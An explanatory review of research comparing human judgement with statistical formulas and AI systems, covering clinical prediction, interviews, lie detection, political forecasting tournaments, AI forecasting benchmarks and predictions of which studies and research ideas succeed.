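*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) is the best-known comparison of judges with models of their own judgements. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on a profile of 11 personality test scores. Psychologists who used the test believed that the pattern of scores mattered, so adding them up would lose most of the meaning. Goldberg fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the formula's predictions and the psychologist's ratings with the patients' recorded diagnoses.

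| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula using five scores | 0.44 |
| Best linear weighting of all 11 scores | 0.46 |

The model was more accurate than the psychologist it was based on in 86% of cases. When Goldberg fitted the models to only a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the models were still more accurate 72% of the time. The simple formula, which added three of the scores and subtracted two others without weighting any of them, did almost as well as the best possible weighting. Robyn Dawes argued for such crude formulas in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979).

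Replacing the typical psychologist with a model raised accuracy by only 0.03, however. The average values in the lens model equation were G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. Perfect consistency would raise the first half of the equation from 0.24 to 0.31, but the model also loses the second half, which contributed nearly 0.05. So the psychologists had some insight that the models lacked, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency. Their weights were a bigger problem. Correcting those as well would have raised accuracy from 0.31 to 0.46, a gain about five times as large as the 0.03 from using the model.

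Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings was more accurate than using a model of a typical psychologist, because their lapses largely cancelled out. Goldberg could not have picked out the best psychologist without the diagnoses. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group, while models of those who disagreed did either much better or much worse.

The study has two limitations. The psychologists never met the patients, so it tested how well they combined information but not how well they gathered it. Their judgements were also scored against other clinicians' diagnoses, which may have been wrong. Karelaia and Hogarth found that models had a smaller advantage over judges who had to find the cues themselves and over more experienced judges. They also found that experts applied their own policies more consistently than novices but weighted the cues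 no better.

In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, people did not improve detectably more when they learned the outcome after each judgement, but they did when someone told them how the cues were related to the outcome. When cues are weak, a single outcome is poor evidence of whether the judgement behind it was sound. A promising candidate may fail through bad luck, for example, and the interviewer may then draw the wrong lesson.

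### Interviews

Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while he was a young psychologist in the Israeli army. One of his duties was to assess candidates for officer training from field tests, other observations and a personal interview. He felt strongly that he got to know each candidate and could tell how the man would do in training and eventually in combat. The officer school's statistics later showed clearly that the assessments had almost no predictive value. As Kahneman and Klein tell it, he believed the statistics but was just as confident about the next candidate. He called this confidence the "illusion of validity".

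Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanael Peterson studied the same illusion in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013). They asked students to predict other students' grades for a semester, using each person's earlier grades and other background information. The participants also interviewed one of the people they were judging, asking whatever they liked, and predicted that person's grades less accurately than the others'. The earlier grades were a good guide, and impressions from the interview distracted participants from them.

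In one version of the experiment, the interviewees secretly answered questions according to a random rule, so many of their answers meant nothing. The interviewers were just as confident in their impressions as they were after honest answers. In another study, people said they would rather have a random interview than no interview. Interviewers can make a coherent story out of almost any set of answers, and that coherence makes them feel they know the person, as it did with Kahneman's officers.

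Interviews can still be useful if the interviewer has less freedom. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores each answer on a scale fixed in advance. Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined decades of hiring research in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). They estimated a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. The figure for structured interviews was lower than in earlier reviews, but it was still the highest of any common selection method, including intelligence tests.

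Kuncel and colleagues conclude, in line with the evidence on formulas, that people are good at collecting information about applicants but much worse at combining it. Kahneman reached a similar view in the army, where he replaced the free-form interview with separate ratings of six traits. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he recalls that the sum of these ratings predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had. To placate the interviewers, he had also let them close their eyes at the end and give an overall impression. To his surprise, this predicted performance as well as the sum did. An overall impression may therefore be useful once someone has carefully judged the parts, even if it is worth little before then.

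### Bad vibes about a person

Outside work, people usually judge others without scoring them on six traits. Someone might meet a possible business partner, feel uneasy and have to decide what to do. In the 2025 forum exchange about vibes, one side advised people not to ignore such a feeling when the other person wants something beyond ordinary contact, such as a date, a joint venture or a confidence. The argument rested only on personal experience that ignoring the feeling had usually been a mistake.

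That experience is weak evidence for the same reason as the nurses' remembered successes, and someone who walks away never finds out whether the other person was honest. One participant in the exchange suggested a better method: keeping a journal of bad vibes and comparing it with what happened later. Even this would miss the people one had avoided.

Research on lie detection comes closest to measuring how accurately people judge others. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special aids or training, whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Police officers and others whose work involves catching liars did no better than anyone else.

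In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* (2011), Maria Hartwig and Bond used the lens model to test whether people misjudge liars because they look for the wrong signs, such as shifty eyes. They found that the behaviour that makes people seem deceptive matches the behaviour of actual liars quite closely, and that people's intuitions were better than their stated theories about lying. In the terms of the equation, G was high but Re was low, because liars don't behave very differently from honest people. Even a perfect judge of demeanour would therefore often be wrong.

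A bad feeling about someone could still be worth acting on if a false alarm would do little harm. Judges in these experiments labelled 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.47 / 0.39, or about 1.2. Suppose that one potential business partner in 20 would cheat you, and that your unease is as informative as a verdict in one of these experiments. Your unease would then move the odds of being cheated from 1:19 to about 1:16, which raises the probability from 5% to 6%.

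Suppose also that turning down an honest partner costs you only £1,000, because another will come along, and that being cheated costs £18,000. Before the bad vibe, the expected cost of accepting is 5% × £18,000 = £900 and that of declining is 95% × £1,000 = £950, so accepting is better. After it, the expected costs are about £1,070 and £940, so declining is better, even though the vibe is barely more accurate than chance.

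But the feeling changed the decision only because the decision was already close. If being cheated would cost you £100,000, you should decline or find some protection however pleasant the person seems, and if it would cost you £5,000, you should accept despite the bad feeling. Because the feeling is such a weak signal, it matters only when the possible loss is between about £16,000 and £22,000. If it were as informative as the Belgian doctors' unease about children who did not look seriously ill, it would matter for any loss between about £750 and £28,000.

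The sceptics in the forum exchange recommended precautions that work whatever the vibe: checking the person's record, investing only what you can afford to lose, and meeting strangers in a public place. Their opponents replied that a charming but harmful person may have plenty of sincere admirers, so asking two or three acquaintances could easily miss the problem. Both points seem right. High stakes justify precautions with everyone, and a bad vibe is a reason for extra caution where those precautions are incomplete.

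How much extra depends on how informative bad vibes are, which nobody in the exchange could say. They might be more informative than the laboratory figures suggest, because the experiments force a verdict on every statement, usually by a stranger, while a strong bad feeling about someone is fairly rare and may build up over several meetings. They could also be less informative. One participant disliked anyone who shared a mannerism with either parent, even after the cause was clear. Others worried about reacting to an accent or to autistic behaviour. Some replied that reflective people overcorrect for prejudice and talk themselves out of heeding real warnings. One described someone who wore robes and claimed to be a Sith Lord, a kind of villain in the *Star Wars* films. Anyone going by gut feeling would have kept away, but a person who discussed it might have accepted that this was only a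 religion.

The calculation also leaves out the harm to the other person. Turning down one honest partner may do you little harm, but everybody may react the same way to someone with an unusual manner, which harms that person a lot. This matters most when an institution makes the decision. Kahneman and Klein say that when banks replaced loan officers' impressions with formulas, decisions became faster and also fairer, because a borrower's sex or race no longer improperly influenced them.

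### When a formula is not available

Klein accepts much of this evidence but doubts how widely it applies. Kahneman and Klein agree on five conditions for replacing a judge with a formula. Its designers need to be confident that they have the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, and a body of similar cases. The benefit must justify the cost of building the formula, and circumstances must be unlikely to change so much that it becomes obsolete. Lending meets these conditions well, but a fire commander at an unfamiliar building has neither the list of variables nor the time. Even a good formula needs supervision, but people tend to become less vigilant once a machine makes the decisions.

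Kuncel and colleagues think people raise some of these objections too freely. They found no evidence that jobs change fast enough to make hiring formulas useless, and a linear formula usually remains accurate despite moderate errors in its weights. If an employer has too few past cases to estimate the weights, it can take them from published research or average the opinions of several experts. If the job changes, an expert can adjust the weights and still use the formula to combine the scores.

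A model of the judge can be built without measured outcomes, and Goldberg proposed it for situations in which nobody has them. One of his examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. She would still need many similar calls to fit the model, and it would keep any mistakes she makes in weighing the signs. Making her judgements consistent would help if her weights were roughly right, but without outcomes she could not find out whether they were.

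## Political forecasters before and after they were scored

Nobody has a formula for predicting whether a government will fall or a ceasefire will hold, so political experts rely on judgement. Until the 1980s, hardly anyone kept count of how often they were right. This put them in much the same position as the psychologist who rarely learned what had become of her callers.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began recording experts' predictions after he noticed that respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed deeply with one another. By 2003, 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism had made more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. A typical question had three possible answers, and the expert divided ten points among them. In an example from Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, the answers were that a country's growth would be below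 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. Tetlock asked experts about their own fields and about others, and published the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

### Experts, amateurs and a chimpanzee

Experts did hardly any better in their own fields than experts from other fields did. They also had trouble beating the base rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recall in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). In the 2005 book, the best human forecasters accounted for about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 25% to 30% for crude extrapolation from each country's recent past and 47% for formal statistical models. Experts still did much better than undergraduates who had read only a short briefing.

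People usually remember the study for a different comparison, between experts and chimpanzees throwing darts. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, repeats the común claim that the experts were barely better than the chimps. Tetlock and his colleagues deny that the study showed experts to be no better than chimps, and some arithmetic shows how an expert can know a good deal and still score worse than a chimp.

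A chimp throwing darts would hit each of the three outcomes equally often, which amounts to giving each a probability of one third. Its Brier score, averaged over the three outcomes, would be 0.22, where lower is better. Suppose an expert always puts 80% on her favourite outcome and 10% on each of the others. She scores 0.02 when the favourite comes true and 0.49 when it doesn't, so she has to be right 57% of the time to match the chimp. If she picks the right outcome half the time, she knows something about politics, but her score of 0.25 is still worse than the chimp's. Tetlock's experts had better discrimination than the chimp but worse calibration.

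Accuracy depended more on how the experts thought than on their qualifications, experience or political leaning, which made little difference. Tetlock used a questionnaire to sort them into "hedgehogs", who explain most things through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and qualify what they say. Foxes were more accurate. They were also better at distinguishing what would happen from what would not, so their accuracy did not come merely from keeping their probabilities close to the chimp's one third. The worst forecasts were hedgehogs' long-range forecasts in their own specialism, probably because knowing more helped them support a story they already believed. Experts whom the news media often consulted were less accurate than obscure ones.

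When Tetlock went back to experts whose predictions had failed, many told him that they had almost been right or had only got the timing wrong. A pundit who never states a probability can make these excuses indefinitely, and has little reason to stop. Tetlock and Gardner point out in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* that a famous commentator who enters a forecasting tournament against ordinary people has a good chance of losing, and would only meet expectations by winning.

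### The intelligence agencies' tournament

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament. It set almost 500 questions, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a given date, and most of them closed within a year. Five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate daily probabilities. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), the project's combined forecasts beat an official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other teams.

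The project assigned volunteers at random to different ways of working, so it could measure what each one did for accuracy:

- **Training.** Some volunteers took a course lasting less than an hour on finding base rates, averaging several estimates and avoiding common biases. Welton Chang and colleagues, in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), found that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years.
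- **Teams.** Volunteers who could share information and argue online were 23% more accurate in the first year than those who worked alone.
- **Aggregation.** The project averaged the forecasts, gave more weight to recent ones and to people with good records, and then pushed the result away from 50%.

The reason for the final push is that if several people each say 70% for different reasons, someone who knew all their reasons would be more confident than any of them. A common formula replaces the average p with pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a is a number above 1 that worked well on past questions. With a = 2, 70% becomes 84%. If everyone is relying on the same newspaper article, the push only makes the group overconfident.

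At the end of each year, the project picked roughly the top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. In the first year, about 60 people out of 2,800 qualified. On the scale used here, their Brier score was about 0.13 and everyone else's was about 0.19 (0.25 and 0.37 on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2).

Some superforecasters must have been lucky, but if luck had been the whole explanation, only about 2% of them would have stayed in the top 2% the following year, and about 70% did. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was around 0.65. This is strong evidence of a lasting skill, though the 70% figure overstates it somewhat because the superforecasters also had the best teammates.

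It is harder to say how much the scoring itself improved anyone's judgement. Chang and colleagues found that practice helped, separately from training and intelligence, as expected when forecasters learn the answers within months. But much of the project's success came from finding people who were already good and giving their forecasts more weight. Scoring was valuable for that alone, because without it the project could not have told these people from confident hedgehogs.

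Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said in an interview that ordinary people had been as accurate as experts in some domains, or maybe more accurate (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He added that the project had not studied the quality of their explanations. A minister may reasonably hesitate to act on a probability from strangers when her own analysts can tell her what is driving events.

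Recent results mostly come from Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells forecasts. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket on 16 races. These scores assume that Mary Peltola won in Alaska, the one race still undecided. Over a third of the gap comes from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the eventual winner 52% and the market gave him 43%. Sixteen races are too few to judge with much confidence which is more accurate.

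### From a base rate to a number

Superforecasters usually start with the base rate, then turn to the details of the case. Suppose they are asked whether a prime minister will leave office within six months, and in similar countries three in ten prime ministers leave each year. If the risk is steady, the base rate for six months is 1 − 0.7^0.5, or about 16%.

The forecaster then reads that a small coalition partner is threatening to walk out over the budget. This seems serious, so she raises her estimate to 30%. Next she looks for reasons she might be wrong. The same party has made this threat twice before, and it would lose seats in an election, so she lowers her estimate to 22%. A teammate mentions a rival who is gathering support inside the prime minister's party, and she settles on 25%. If a month passes and nothing happens, only five months of risk remain, and she should drop to about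 21%.

Only the first and last steps involve a calculation. The method gives her no way to work out that the coalition quarrel is worth 14 points instead of 5 or 30. She relies on her feeling about how much such quarrels matter, and another forecaster with the same notes might have written 18%. Her method breaks one vague question into several smaller ones, and she answers most of those by informal judgement too.

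She can check these guesses against her score. Moving from 16% to 25% raises her squared error by about 0.04 if the prime minister survives and lowers it by about 0.14 if he goes. Over many such questions, her adjustments will reduce her average error if leaders in this kind of trouble fall more than about one time in five.

Tetlock and his colleagues note that the best forecasters also tend to make fine distinctions. A forecast of 25% can be scored more precisely than a "maybe."

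### Looking further ahead

Forecasts are less accurate for more distant dates, but better forecasters can predict further ahead. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. But almost all the tournament's questions were about the coming year, and people often want to know about the next decade or two.

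Kahneman and Klein, who thought long-term political forecasts were close to hopeless, asked readers to imagine that the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. This is a good argument that some things are unforeseeable, but not that everything is. Kahneman and Klein also relied on Tetlock's 2005 results, which mostly concerned forecasts of one to five years. Tetlock and his colleagues say the study had no data on whether longer forecasts were futile.

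Such data are scarce, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that both sides in the debate mostly trade anecdotes about forecasts that came true or failed badly. But Tetlock had also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 some long-range questions, and in 2022 he and his colleagues could score the answers.

The participants judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether particular borders would change or regions break away. They had to work fast. Most of them finished the nuclear questions, 21 candidates at three time horizons each, in about an hour, so these were quick informal judgements by people with varying amounts of relevant knowledge. Tetlock and colleagues counted as specialists those who had worked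 or published on the subject. The Brier scores were:

| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Other participants | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| "Nothing will change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Base rate, known afterwards | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other participants | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
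| "Nothing will change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Base rate, known afterwards | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists were clearly better than the other participants, even at 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that came within 25 years and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% from the others. On borders, specialist knowledge did not help, and errors grew about two and a half times as fast with time. Both groups still did slightly better than the base rate at 25 years, which is respectable because nobody in 1997 could have known what that rate would be.

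The nuclear result depends on only India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers. India had already exploded a device in 1974, and the other two were known to be working on weapons. The researchers had deliberately chosen subjects that change slowly, and they say they posed easy questions in a placid period of history. They showed that some people's quick judgements can stay useful for 25 years when the causes are already visible and move slowly. Kahneman and Klein could still be right about the next Hitler, and the border questions suggest that specialists can't assume their own subject is one of the predictable ones.

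A single event could also have changed which group scored better. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 on the 10-year and 25-year questions against the others' 0.73. We can't tell from twenty-five years without a nuclear war whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

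Participants who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening in the first five years usually raised their estimate too little for later dates, a mistake anyone can check for in their own long-range beliefs. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance of happening within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The participants seem to have stuck too close to their first estimate, although this calculation assumes that the risk stays constant. The nuclear specialists came closest to the calculated figures.

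Averaging people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. A more elaborate method that tries to combine different people's information did best at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average was slightly better at 25. The researchers suggest that people have different useful facts about the next ten years, but most of their disagreement about the next 25 is noise.

### AI systems as forecasters

By late 2026, AI systems forecast world events about as well as the best humans, at least on the kinds of question used in tournaments. The forecasting site Metaculus tests this by giving the same questions to a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, and hiding the humans' answers from the AI systems. A negative score means the humans won, and zero means a tie. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer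 2026 score was statistically indistinguishable from a tie (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), though four of the ten humans still beat every individual AI system.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. On its scale, answering 50% to every question scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100. In October 2026 Harford reported scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for general-purpose AI models without special tuning. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, so both superforecasters and AI systems are far from perfect.

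These superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the AI systems answered different questions later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says the benchmark adjusts for question difficulty, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some questions meant to require judgement, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are a matter of looking up statistics. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but these are fair criticisms of ForecastBench. They apply less to the Metaculus result, because humans and machines answered the same questions at the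 same time.

Metaculus publishes the instructions for its own basic forecasting systems, which use a method much like the human forecaster's. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be no, and one way it could be yes. It then has to give a probability, bearing in mind that the world usually changes slowly. The instructions contain no rule for turning those notes into a number, and the forecaster had no such rule for the coalition quarrel either.

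Adding AI systems to a team helps only if they are good. A team of all 274 in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the humans, far worse than a team of the top ten.

AI systems seem to be weaker on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought that top superforecasters were still ahead. Policymakers especially need answers to conditional questions, but these are harder to score because only one of the scenarios being compared ever happens. The tournaments also provide little evidence yet about long-range forecasts. All the questions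 in the spring 2026 tournament resolved within about five months, and no AI system has had time to build a ten-year record.

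## Researchers guessing which studies and which ideas will hold up

Much of scientists' work depends on forecasts. They build on published findings they expect to be true and start projects they expect to work. Scientists are fairly good at telling which published findings will hold up, but the little evidence available suggests that experts do no better than chance at guessing which of two new ideas will work better.

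### Betting on replications

A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether the effect reappears. Several large projects have done this for findings in psychology, economics and social science, and about half of the effects did not reappear. Before four of these projects announced their results, researchers recruited through blogs, mailing lists and Twitter guessed whether each finding would replicate. They first gave probabilities in a survey, then traded contracts that paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't. A final price of 0.70 therefore amounted to a group forecast of 70%.

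In *Predicting replicability*, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled the forecasts for 103 findings. They counted a forecast as right if it fell on the correct side of 50%.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
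| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The economics result is less impressive than it looks, because anyone who expected every finding to hold up would also have scored 61%. In the first psychology project, expecting every finding to fail would have been more accurate than the survey.

The forecasters were too optimistic. Market prices implied that 63% of the findings would replicate, but 49% did. Their predictions of failure were therefore more reliable than their predictions of success. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, only three replicated, while 25 of the 72 they expected to replicate failed. Some of those 25 effects may be real, since the replications in two of the projects could have missed effects smaller than those originally reported.

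*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of classic experiments, found somewhat weaker results. The market and the survey each predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes correctly, or 64%. Traders were again too optimistic, expecting 70% of the experiments to replicate when 57% did.

### What gives a weak finding away

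The forecasters had links to the original papers, which usually gave a strong clue in the form of a p-value. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect, and journal editors have traditionally wanted it below 0.05. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated (34 of 46), compared with 28% of the others (16 of 57). Someone who expected only the findings with the smaller p-values to replicate would therefore have correctly predicted 75 of the 103 results, the same number as the market.

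Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) likewise reports that simple statistical rules do nearly as well as the markets. But market prices correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58) than the two p-value categories did (0.46), perhaps because prices can reflect degrees of doubt.

The p-value is informative because a study with a lower one is more likely to replicate. If a study gets a p-value of exactly 0.05 and its estimate of the effect is exactly right, a second study of the same size has only a 50% chance of getting below 0.05. If the first p-value was 0.005, the chance is about 80%. Questionable research practices increase this difference, because a researcher who tries several analyses can often push a chance result just under 0.05 but will struggle to get it under 0.005. A real effect also usually produces a smaller p-value in a larger sample.

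People with no training can predict to some extent which studies will replicate. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, showed 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short, plain-language descriptions of 27 findings. Participants who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw the strength of the original evidence, given as a number and in words such as "moderate evidence", were right 67% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*, 14 of the 27 findings had replicated, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

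The description alone helped because surprising findings replicate less often. One study's claim was that comparing yourself with a widely admired person lowers your well-being. Most adults have some experience of that, so they can judge how plausible it is without knowing statistics, which they could not do for a claim about protein folding. In this case, though, judging from experience led most of them to expect that the finding would replicate, and it didn't.

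Participants in this study were usually right when they largely agreed. According to the researchers' summary, Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, they largely agreed that ten of the findings would replicate and four would not, and they were right about 13 of those 14. They were divided on the other 13, five of which replicated. These figures combine both groups of participants, so some of the agreement reflects the information about the strength of the evidence.

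Lay people did badly when they had to read the papers themselves. In *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2022) gave online workers the original abstract and methods section, without the results, for 89 psychology studies. The workers' average forecast gave every study a better than 50% chance of replicating, but only 40% did, and the forecasts did not distinguish the studies that replicated from those that didn't. The workers had taken the task seriously, and correctly reported the number of participants in 92% of their answers.

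When the workers said they clearly understood an abstract, they gave the finding an average 74% chance of replicating, but only 32% of these findings did. When they had no idea what the abstract meant, they gave the finding a 61% chance, and 52% replicated. They seem to have treated clarity as a sign of truth. Their ratings of how surprising each finding was didn't reliably predict replication either. These studies were harder to judge than those used by Hoogeveen and colleagues (surveys of researchers were only 58% accurate on a similar set), so we can't be certain that the raw text caused the workers' errors. Still, lay participants in the earlier study may have done well partly because experts wrote the descriptions.

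More expertise does not clearly help. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, found that beginners classified 69% of claims correctly, while people with more experience of evaluating such research classified 61% correctly. The difference could easily be due to chance. They also describe a survey about five cancer experiments in mice, none of which replicated. The experts surveyed had written about 90 papers each on average, and they were right 30% of the time.

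### Two ideas, one winner

A researcher choosing between new ideas has no p-value to go by. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI experts choose without one. They took pairs of methods that an earlier paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The winner was the method that did better on more of that earlier paper's benchmarks. Judges read a summary of each method, without any results, and were asked to pick the winner.

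In the human test, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 pairs, with five researchers on each topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, and about two thirds of them had published on the topic they judged. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%.

Wen and colleagues also report a higher accuracy of 60%, which they got by picking the best researcher on each topic after seeing the scores. This isn't evidence of skill, because if five people flipped coins for nine pairs, the average number per topic, the luckiest would get about 69% right. The researchers did share some impressions, since they sided with their group's majority 75% of the time, compared with about 69% for coin-flippers. But these impressions didn't help them pick the winner. With only 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%, so the researchers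 may have a little skill that the test was too small to detect.

Wen and colleagues then trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and let it search older papers. It was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of all 1,585 test pairs. Without this training, it scored about 52%, and other leading models of the time did about as badly. When it was trained to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored only 48%. The successful version learned from the outcomes and could not explain its choices, so it is a fairly pure case of trained judgement in a machine.

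### Why ideas are harder to judge than findings

Researchers judging a published finding can see its result, but for an untested idea they have only a description. If this is why they predict untested ideas badly, they should also do badly at predicting new social science experiments. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* covers a US defence research programme that tested 22 hypotheses in new settings, and it found little evidence that researchers could predict the results. Possible reasons the paper gives include the missing p-values, the small sample and an unfamiliar kind of statistical test.

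Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analysed predictions by 640 professionals and found them no better than simple rules such as "the intervention will have no effect". Chandrashekar and colleagues cite other surveys in which forecasts of new experiments correlated with the results. Both findings could be true, because people can rank experiments by effect size roughly correctly and still greatly overestimate the effects.

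However, the trained model often picked the winner from the same kind of descriptions the experts had, so the descriptions must contain useful cues that the experts missed or misread. Mathematical complexity may have misled them. When the more mathematical idea in a pair was the loser, the experts often chose it anyway, and the model made this mistake less often. The model may have relied on superficial cues of its own, a possibility Wen and colleagues tried to rule out but could not. It also judged 33 unpublished ideas against standard methods and was right on 21, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

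Researchers get little feedback on their guesses because ideas take a long time to test. When other researchers carried out the unpublished ideas, each took about 103 hours. At that rate, testing one idea for each of the model's 6,000 training pairs would take one person about 300 working years. The model's improvement after training suggests that feedback matters. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), smaller models trained on outcomes matched or beat leading models on a similar task. But feedback alone was not enough, since GPT-3.5, an older model, improved only from 45% to 54% after training on the same 6,000 pairs.

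Slow feedback also can't be the whole difference between the two tasks, because lay people did fairly well on replications with no feedback. Nobody in these studies trained researchers on thousands of scored pairs, so the idea that they would improve as the model did is a guess. Anyone can try a simple version of this training by covering the results table in a paper and guessing which method won. Karelaia and Hogarth's review gives some reason to doubt that it would help, because people in the experiments they covered learned little from outcomes alone.

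Journals mostly publish successes, which could teach researchers to expect too much of new ideas. The optimism in the replication markets fits this. But general optimism would favour both ideas in a pair equally, so it can't explain why experts chose the wrong one. The model also learned from published papers, so the published record contains enough information to do better than the experts. For replications, selective publishing may help forecasters, because it is one reason a p-value just under 0.05 is suspicious.

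The methods in each pair may also have been unusually close in performance, since someone had thought both worth testing and really bad ideas seldom get that far. Wen and colleagues call the experts' 45 pairs a challenging subset, and the model did worse on them too. In Hoogeveen and colleagues' study, participants' predictions were of little use on the findings the participants disagreed about, so a test of only those findings would have made them look unskilled. Close pairs seem likely to explain part of the experts' poor score. Finding out how much would require checking whether experts do better when one method wins by a wide margin, and Wen and colleagues don't report this.

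### Research taste

AI researchers call the ability to choose good problems and methods "research taste", and in 2026 several groups tried to measure it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After researchers discussed their scores in pairs, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements they felt strongly about. This figure compares researchers from different discussions, so the rise was not simply due to partners persuading each other. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading the proposals.

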